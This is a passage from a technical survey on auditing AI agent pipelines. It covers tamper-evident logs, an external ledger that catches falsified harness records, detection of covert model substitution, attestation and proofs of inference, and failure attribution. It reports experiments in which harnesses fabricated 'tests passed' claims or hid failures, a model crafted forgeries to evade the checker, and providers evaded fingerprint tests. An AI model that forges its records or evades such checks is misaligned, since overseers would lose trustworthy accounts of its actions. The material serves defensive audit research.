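A chain also protects only the fields included in the hash. In Dai and colleagues' database, each row's hash covers the writer, position, event type and content, but not the time, so someone with full control of the database could change an event's recorded time without breaking the chain.

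### Merkle trees

An auditor who holds only the head of a chain has to work through every later entry to confirm that an early one belongs to it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The log's owner hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. For four entries, the calculation is

L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃), L₄ = H(e₄)

N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

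R₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄).

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that e₃ is there, the owner supplies L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes e₃, combines the result with L₄ to get N₃₄, combines that with N₁₂, and checks that the answer equals the root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n for n entries, which is 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. The auditor need not see any other entry, which helps when the others concern different customers.

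A consistency proof shows that a longer log contains the earlier log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, R₃ = H(N₁₂ ‖ L₃), and the log now has four. The owner supplies N₁₂, L₃ and L₄. The auditor calculates R₃ from N₁₂ and L₃, then R₄ from all three. If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the first three entries are the same as before. This proof also needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

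The owner could still keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Every proof would succeed, because each log is internally consistent. The auditors would detect this only by comparing the roots they received. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of multi-agent systems, traces its defences against this to earlier work on file servers that give different users different histories.

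### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

If the operator signs the head of the log, nobody without the key can substitute another log, and the operator can't easily disown the one it signed. Nian and colleagues grade record protection at four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signed records rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. This ranking makes sense when the threat is an intruder, but it is less helpful when the operator is being audited, because an operator with the key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

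A timestamp from an outside service makes a log harder to rewrite. The service signs the log's head together with the current time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then. An operator who alters the March log in May cannot get a March timestamp for the altered version. But the operator could have prepared two versions in March, had each one timestamped, and decided later which to show.

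An outside witness can prevent that by storing a single series of heads for each log, because any later version must then agree with the whole series. If the witness stores a head only once a day, the operator has up to a day to rewrite recent entries without leaving evidence.

In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Halo-record* described a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and adds each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a hash-chained file. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the data itself. An operator could later delete all of one day's records and recalculate the chain, and the file would still verify. A witness that had stored the number of records and the chain's latest hash at the end of that day would expose the deletion.

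Zhao's result on integrity implies that a witness to the log cannot reveal an action that the package never recorded. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in presenting such a witness as the remedy for missing records in general. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting the witness service, and says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Records that were false when written

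Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain ensures that a record is true. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it recorded the model as saying that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed, which the model never said. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Their survey of sixteen frameworks suggests that developers rarely provide even a chain. Thirteen of the frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, keep no audit log that preserves its history. The other three write their own append-only logs, and one of these adds a checksum that it calculates itself. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and it had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen frameworks and also found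 that none passed. For this property, people checked only the disputed framework, aider, and agreed with the first model that it had no such log. The survey excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls (9.0%) were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. Among 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

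### What a careful reader misses

Dai and colleagues tested whether three language models and a panel of people could tell when someone had altered the record of a coding task. They took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, either removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. The readers saw one record at a time and had to say whether it had been altered.

| Reader | Correctly named the software fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
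|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 86.7% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96.2% | 41.1% | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The records helped the models find the fault in the software. When given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. The models were much worse at telling whether a record had been altered. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by flagging two in five genuine records as altered. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude Sonnet 5's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five of Gemini's.

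The models also overestimated the share of evidence for their answers that was corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. They did so even under a lenient standard, which counts anything other than the agent's own words as corroborated, including tool output that the harness saved.

All the readers found missing items harder to spot than invented ones. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. Both did better with the invented test results. Claude Sonnet 5 questioned all 14, but when the researchers asked it only what had happened in those runs, it always quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report.

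The exact detection rates depend on how well the researchers hid their changes. They refined the changes over five rounds, until a Claude model shown both copies could not reliably pick the altered one. DeepSeek could still pick it slightly more often than chance. Cruder changes would be easier to notice, and a determined forger might hide changes better than the researchers' script did.

### A ledger at two boundaries

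Dai and colleagues address this by keeping a second record of the run outside the harness. A harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on files and programs. A proxy between the harness and the model provider copies every request and reply, while operating system tracing records every program that starts and every file that changes. Both streams go into a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot edit, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest hash.

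A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It divides both into items, such as one reply from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. Let L be the items in the ledger and R the items in the record. The program looks for

L \ R, items in the ledger that the record lacks, and

R \ L, items in the record that the ledger lacks.

A missing reply appears in L \ R, and an invented one appears in R \ L. If the harness rewrote an item, the original is in L \ R and the new version is in R \ L. Comparing in only one direction would miss either omissions or inventions.

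The program needs a short rule for each harness's file format and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds. For example, aider prints an error message when it can't parse the model's edit, and the message can look like a reply from the model. The exemptions depend on where the text occurs rather than on its wording, which an attacker could copy.

The comparison does not rely on anyone's judgement. This mattered, because when Dai and colleagues gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers named the fault no more often than with the record alone. Reading is also slow. According to Kuan, July's break-in at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over five days. A person reading one action a minute without a break would need twelve days.

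### How many alterations the comparison caught

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New runs in five record formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 with the full list |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
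| Same rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Inventions by a model that knew the rules | 65 of 100 | – |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues committed the rules and exemptions before any of those records existed. The comparison flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but in each case SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 4%, though the runs cover only fourteen tasks and so are not fully independent. Every record failed when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the lack of false alarms wasn't simply due to loose rules.

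The 109 of 115 result is weaker evidence of how the method would work on unfamiliar records, because the researchers extended the exemption after reading these records. With only the exemptions chosen beforehand, the program would have flagged about a third of the genuine records. Most of these flags were harmless and occurred because the harness saved a final tool output but never sent it back to the model. An auditor who meets a new harness should expect to need a similar trial period. The 52 of 56 result also depends on a correction to the scoring script. The original script could not read one harness's database properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions there.

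In the last test, a DeepSeek model received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and tried to add a fabricated item that the program would accept. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated something the agent had really said succeeded, because the program checked only whether an item existed in the ledger. The researchers then required each repetition to have its own ledger entry, except where a harness legitimately stores the same tool output twice. The repaired program stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from Cline, another coding harness.

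### What the ledger cannot settle

The ledger is independent of the harness, but in these experiments the operator ran both, and an operator could rewrite the ledger to match a false record. The best protection is a copy that the operator does not hold. OpenAI had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with the two other harnesses, OpenAI returned copies of only 73% of the calls. Dai and colleagues also retrieved the copies for the main runs within 24 hours, so an auditor who arrives months later may find fewer. If the company that operates the agents also provides the model, as when OpenAI runs its own agents, the provider's copy is not independent of the operator.

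A harness could also deceive both the model and the auditor. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test result into a pass before the model or the record received it. The proxy recorded the false result because that is what the harness sent to the model. But the operating system recorded each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. In two runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the record alone and correctly reported that the fault remained, then wrongly changed its answer after seeing the ledger.

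The output of a run's last tool call is a weak point. The harness never sends it back to the model, so the proxy has no copy, and the environment side records only the exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, so it misses any text fabricated there.

The method depends on the harness reaching models and the internet only through the proxy. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness on an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. Their tests covered five coding harnesses on tasks lasting at most seven minutes. A business pipeline that uses many outside services would have more boundaries to monitor.

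The ledger adds little overhead compared with running the agents. It needs about 1.08 times the storage of the record it checks. The researchers' version took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at each step and the system kept every version. The proxy delayed a model call by about 1.2 milliseconds.

Checking an action before it runs adds a slight delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, with 99% of delays under 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, 200 tool calls would add less than two seconds to a run, while a single model reply can take 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis also signs and chains its records, but they are independent only if someone other than the team running the agents controls Aegis.

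### PeerReview

Comparing records kept by different parties is an old idea in computing. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and other computers act as its witnesses.

*CFT-Forensics* (2023) describes the exchange. When node x sends a message to node y, it attaches a hash from its own log and a signature. Node y replies with a hash from its log and its own signature, and both store a copy of the message. The nodes also pass these signatures on to the signer's witnesses. If x later leaves the message out of its log, the log will conflict with a commitment that x signed and others hold. Node x therefore cannot hide a message that reached an honest party, as it could if it kept its chain to itself.

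The witnesses then check whether the node behaved correctly. As *TNIC* (2025) explains, a witness stores the state the node should have been in at log entry n. The witness fetches the later entries and replays them from that state on a reference copy of the node's software. If the copy sends a different message from the one in the log, the witness has proof of a fault.

Haeberlen and colleagues' system provides two guarantees. First, if a node's fault affects an honest node, the system eventually detects the fault and links it to the faulty node with evidence that node can't refute. Second, an honest node can always defend itself against a false accusation. This requires the node itself or at least one of its witnesses to be honest. A node that merely ignores a message is suspected rather than exposed, because other nodes can't distinguish this from a slow network. It can clear itself by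 acknowledging the message.

The system cannot detect some faults. A weather station that reports a breeze as a gale still follows the protocol, and the witnesses would need another weather station to find the error. Two dishonest nodes can also conceal a message between them if it has no effect on anyone else. Guaranteed detection limits the system to networks of hundreds of nodes, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes. If the operators accept a high probability of detection instead, the network can be much larger.

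### Why replay is harder with language models

PeerReview requires an honest node to do the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a witness that runs the same prompt again may get a different answer even when nothing is wrong. *AUDITA* points to a later system, CSAR, that recorded random choices as well as inputs so that witnesses could replay them. *AUDITA* itself records the random seed and a hash of the model.

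This may still not be enough for a commercial model, because the witness needs the same model and the provider may have withdrawn it or never released it. Small rounding differences between machines can also change one word, and then all the text that follows it.

Even a perfect replay would prove only that the model produced a given text from a given prompt. It would not show that the text was appropriate, because no reference program defines what the agent should have done. Haeberlen and colleagues make a similar distinction between breaking a protocol and acting against its purpose.

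A witness could instead replay only the harness, which is ordinary software, and treat the model's recorded replies as inputs. This would detect a modified harness but not necessarily SWE-agent's missing tool calls, because SWE-agent drops them even when unmodified, and a replay would save the same incomplete record. Dai and colleagues found the gaps by comparing two accounts of one run, which did not require reproducing it.

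### Signed receipts for tool calls

A receipt covers a single action instead of a whole run. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a layer between the agent and its tools that issues one for each call:

Rᵢ = ⟨id, tool, H(arguments), H(result), tᵢ, σ⟩,

where id identifies the action, tᵢ is the time and σ is a signature by a separate verification service. The layer hashes the arguments, forwards the call, hashes the result, and sends everything to the service to sign.

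Receipts are compact and reveal little because they store hashes, but this also limits what an auditor can learn. Someone who already has an email can confirm that it matches the receipt, but the lender's auditor could not search the receipts alone for medical terms. Short or predictable values are less private, because anyone can hash the likely answers and see which one matches. Gupta's format also has no field for the person or grant behind the call. Nothing in it links one receipt to the next, so an auditor cannot tell from the receipts alone that one is missing unless the identifiers run in sequence.

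Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected because every valid call must pass through the layer, but this is true only if the tools reject calls without a receipt. The prototype's signing service also runs on the same machine as the agent, so an operator who controls the machine may be able to control the service. An outside party could sign the receipt instead. If the vendor signed an acknowledgement of every message it received from the lender, as a node does in PeerReview, the lender could not later remove a message without contradicting a signature that the vendor holds.

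### Three extra messages to the vendor

In the constructed loan pipeline, all outgoing messages pass through a mail gateway that the lender's security team runs. The gateway holds 403 messages that the pipeline sent to the vendor in March, while the pipeline's own log has 400. The auditor matches the two sets by content, using each log entry only once. Every logged message has a counterpart at the gateway, so the log contains no made-up messages, but three messages at the gateway have no entry in the log.

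Two of them are exact copies of summaries that the log lists once. The coordinator's side apparently sent them again, perhaps after a connection failed. They comply with the lender's policy D-3 because the originals did. The auditor would have missed both by checking only whether each text appeared somewhere in the log, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues' first program missed repeated sentences.

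The third message is validly signed with the reader's credential. It went directly to the vendor and quotes a diagnosis from an applicant's medical note. The diagnosis is on D-3's list of illnesses, medicines and treatments, so the message breaks the policy. The decision rule requires only one authenticated violation, so this message is enough to contradict the lender's claim that no medical information reached the vendor.

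The auditor can reach this verdict without showing that the gateway captured every message. The lender's ownership of the gateway also matters little, because the lender has little reason to invent a message that disproves its own claim, and the vendor's log can confirm that the message was received. If all 403 messages had complied, the auditor would have had to ask whether the security team could have removed one that did not. The signature ties the message to the reader's credential, but it does not show whether the reader's model wrote it.

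## How to check which model and code ran

In the constructed loan pipeline, the vendor replaced the scorer's model on 12 March, and every signature still verified. A provider can save money by quietly serving a cheaper model than the one advertised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A provider may also switch models for harmless reasons, such as heavy demand, but the customer still doesn't get the advertised model.

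Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked four models 500 times each, and the answers gave only a family name and a developer. When they asked about size or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. They then gave three of the models hidden instructions, as a provider could, saying that the model was Meta's Llama, and the models generally said they were. The model name returned with each reply is also unreliable, because the service's operator can write anything in that field.

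### Substitution in commercial services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), a fingerprint test pointed to a different model from the advertised one, and in three more the match was unusually weak. For example, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

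In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller has little reason to make that swap, so these may be test errors rather than cheating. The test also missed a serious problem. It identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% at Google's own service to about 37% at the resellers, and the tests do not show why.

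In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (services that forward requests to a model provider) on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models usually miss, then compared each relay's accuracy with that of the official service. They flagged seven of the ten low-priced relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag. One relay matched the official accuracy on Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points below it in the second, so passing the test one month is weak evidence that a relay would pass it the next.

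Neither sample was random. Both studies tested intermediaries, so their rates don't apply to the developers' own services. A lower score isn't enough to identify the model that answered, because changed instructions or settings can also lower accuracy. But a pipeline may depend on an intermediary without its customers knowing. For instance, the vendor in the loan example could be buying its model through a relay.

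### Comparing outputs

If the advertised model is public, an auditor can run a copy and check whether it would plausibly have written the replies. The company TokenRhythm Technologies describes one such test in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and feeds each reply through the copy, which assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word. The score of a reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

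where sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the copy would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A genuine reply should score near zero.

Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores balance around zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce. The test costs less than $0.16 in charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%.

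The table gives the detection rates in simulated audits of a service that advertises Qwen3.8-27B but answers some requests with another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
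| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model on two hosts. With fixed settings and short replies, the test detected it at similar rates on both hosts (33% and 42% when it answered a tenth of the requests), so the developer's default settings probably kept the test from detecting it.

For a closed model, the auditor has to compare replies with those from the official service. Wu and colleagues did this in simulations and detected the substitution 94% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a tenth of Opus's answers, but only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of Astra's. They describe these rates as optimistic because they had chosen the questions using the same substitutes. Quantization is even harder to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies by full and quantized versions of four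 models, and the classifiers did no better than guessing.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint test compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with a database of answers from known models. It suggests which model answered, whereas some tests only detect a difference. When Zhang and colleagues tried their fingerprint method on six services whose models they knew, it wrongly reported a substitution in 3% of cases where there was none and missed 5% of actual substitutions. The corresponding error rates for a general comparison of output distributions were 4.7% and 18.7%.

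These rates assume that the provider isn't trying to evade the test. A provider that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A weaker model can also learn to pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. An auditor can make evasion harder by hiding varied questions in normal traffic, but the evidence remains statistical.

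### Recomputing the output

An auditor with the model's weights can also check a particular reply by running the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

The results rarely match exactly, because of the same rounding differences that hinder replay by a witness. These differences can arise even on one machine, depending on how it groups requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and gave 80 different replies. A useful check has to allow for this variation but still detect when a different model ran.

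*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer at every 32nd token. The auditor recomputes these values and accepts small differences. *TOPLOC* reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a separate threshold for each model, they could detect 4-bit quantization from the same saved values within a few tokens.

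Matching values prove only that the values correspond to the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it once to get the right values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as honest service, but processing finished text costs less than generating it, so the provider might still save money.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, prevents this by fixing the randomness. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise g, scaled by the temperature T, to every candidate's score ℓ and taking the highest total. If both sides start from the same random seed, they get the same noise. Let t* be the token the provider returned and t̂ the one the auditor gets. The difference is

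δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]).

The score for each token is zero when the tokens agree, and small when they differ but the two candidates were nearly tied. For honest providers, the tokens agreed more than 98% of the time. Averaged over 300 tokens, the score separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens, and when honest providers used different GPUs, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one model.

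The check adds no overhead for the provider, but the auditor needs the weights, the seed and the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these. A provider could still give them to an outside auditor under a duty of confidentiality.

### How many calls to check

An auditor need not recompute every call. If a provider substitutes a share s of calls, and a check recognises a substituted call with probability d, then n random checks find at least one with probability

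1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ.

For s = 1%, d = 1 and n = 300, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%.

This assumes that the auditor picks calls at random from the whole period, after the provider has answered them, and that the provider can't treat those calls differently. If so, the result holds even if the substituted calls are clustered. But a sample drawn only from 1–11 March would miss a change made on 12 March.

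The 95% figure also depends on the check detecting every substituted call. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest calls has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 calls from an honest provider, so the auditor needs a second, stricter check for flagged calls. Replies of only a few tokens, such as a credit score, are too short for Token-DiFR to detect a quantized model, although saved intermediate values might be enough.

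The provider could still have substituted the model even if 300 checks found nothing. If it had used another model for one of the 400 credit scores, 300 perfect checks would have a 75% chance of finding it.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the machine that runs the model supplies signed evidence of its software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an attestation process with four main steps that covers an Intel processor and the GPUs attached to it.

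1. At start-up, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The signed report should also include a random number supplied by the party asking for it, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. A verifier checks the signature and certificates and compares the measurement with the one expected from the approved software. It needs one report from the processor and another from the GPU.
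4. The relying party, such as a lender about to send customer data, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. It can enforce the decision by withholding a key. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a server that releases keys only to a machine with the right measurement.

An auditor also needs to connect this evidence about a machine to a particular reply. Otherwise, a provider could show the auditor one machine and answer customers from another. To make the connection, the attested software can create a signing key that never leaves the protected memory and use it to sign replies, and the chip can include the matching public key in its report. If the software loads the model's weights after start-up, the measurement identifies the model only if the measured code also checks the weights against a fixed hash.

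Attestation adds little overhead compared with cryptographic proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a performance loss of about 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured 1.16 seconds for one attestation of a processor and GPU. The protection depends on the hardware generation. The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and the links between GPUs unprotected, while the newer Blackwell system encrypts those links.

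A genuine report can also describe software that nobody should trust. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of commercial services, found one whose start-up script was measured correctly but let the operator log in remotely. The verifier therefore needs published code from which it can reproduce the expected measurement, and someone has to read that code. Another service in the review left the GPU report out of its evidence, so customers could not check the GPU.

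The scheme also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Physical attacks on secure hardware are known, and according to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee. Physical attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud security because the party under suspicion may own the building that houses the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

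A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that those weights turn this prompt into this reply. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them.

Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply with an older system, zkLLM. That estimate multiplies the time to prove one pass through the model by 2,000, whereas newer systems cover a whole text in one pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving a request of this length costs about 6.4 cents,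 so proving 400 would cost about $26. One processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds.

Sable has two serious limitations. First, it suits only open models, because it is not zero-knowledge and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Second, it avoids rounding differences by proving an integer version of the model, so a provider that wants its replies proved has to serve that version instead of the original. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions.

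Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one output token and does not check the random choice of words. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, credits it with much smaller proofs and machine-checked security arguments.

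Proving times elsewhere vary widely, from 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token in the developers' own figures collected by *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Tests by other people can be slower. DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens a minute with their system, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens with it, using GPT-2 Small, a very small model. Much of that time was probably fixed overhead, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

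Song's design leaves the provider's model unchanged and proves only random parts of the computation. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for sampled calls. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, so a provider could take 49% of a reply's tokens from another model and still produce a valid proof. Stricter settings are possible but require more computation, and the prototype already takes 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The proof that this version hides the weights is unfinished.

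*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that gives up more certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the computation and reveals a few randomly chosen paths through them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, the method assumes that different models produce distinguishable intermediate values.

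### What a proof of computation leaves open

A perfect proof would establish that a given model produced a given reply from a given prompt, but the reply could still be false. For example, if an applicant forged a payslip, the approved scorer would calculate a score from the forged income, and the proof would still be valid.

The same applies to tools. If an agent asks a credit bureau for an applicant's debts and gets the wrong figure, the model's computation is still correct. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next guarantees, so an auditor has to check those outputs against the tool's own records.

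Some software, possibly including the harness, also falls outside the proof. A program between the customer and the model can add instructions to the prompt or change the reply. In Wu and colleagues' tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. Five reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The tests could not show whether these relays had added hidden text or counted tokens differently. If a proof identifies the exact prompt and reply, the customer can detect such changes by comparing them with its own copies.

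That comparison would not show what else happened to the data. In the loan example, the vendor could copy every applicant's summary to another system and still prove that the approved model calculated all 400 scores.

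## How investigators find the agent and step at fault

Even with reliable records of what every agent did in a failed run, an investigator has to work out which agent caused the failure and which step was decisive. Researchers call this failure attribution. Automated methods are still poor at it, especially at finding the step, and in the largest real case so far it isn't clear that any single agent was to blame.

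### Why the agent that acted last may not be at fault

Suppose a researcher agent looks up when a bridge opened, a checker compares the researcher's facts with their sources, and a writer produces a short history. The date in the source is 1923, but the researcher writes 1932, the checker approves it, and the writer copies it into the history. The writer acted last and wrote the false sentence, but its job was to use the facts the checker had approved.

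*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and the responsible agent as the one that acts at that step. By this definition, the checker is at fault. The researcher's mistake was still recoverable, because catching such mistakes was the checker's job. In a pipeline without a checker, the researcher would be at fault. If the checker had corrected the year and the writer had used 1932 anyway, the writer would be at fault.

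This definition suits a developer who wants to know what to repair. It works less well for assigning responsibility, because it would never identify a researcher agent that misreads dates in every second run as long as a checker came after it. An auditor should therefore report the earlier mistake as well. The definition also depends on each agent's job. If the operator's configuration never told the checker to verify dates, the case for blaming the checker is much weaker.

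### Benchmarks for failure attribution

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step at fault, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, marked the responsible agent and decisive step in each failure, and tested three automated methods. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

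The task was difficult partly because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. In the bridge example, such a log would not show whether the checker received the source. Chen and colleagues examined the benchmark's 184 failures and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from outputs alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. One system assembles a new team of agents for each task, one has fixed roles, and one is a single coding agent whose modules count as separate components. A program placed between each system and its language model captured every request and reply. The records also include each system's configuration and design, and each failure comes with an environment for rerunning it. Experts labelled the failures independently, then settled the uncertain cases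 together. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The table gives average accuracy across the three systems. In the last column, the method did not have the correct answer to the task the agents failed, as is often the case in a real investigation.

| Technique | Right agent | Right step | Right step, correct answer unknown |
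|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole record at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Model reads one step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Model repeatedly picks the half that contains the error | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Agent searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Agent searches the record and re-runs parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Repeated halving probably does badly because one wrong early choice discards the part of the record that contains the error. The five techniques do not include specialised ones such as AgenTracer, so the table may understate what current methods can do.

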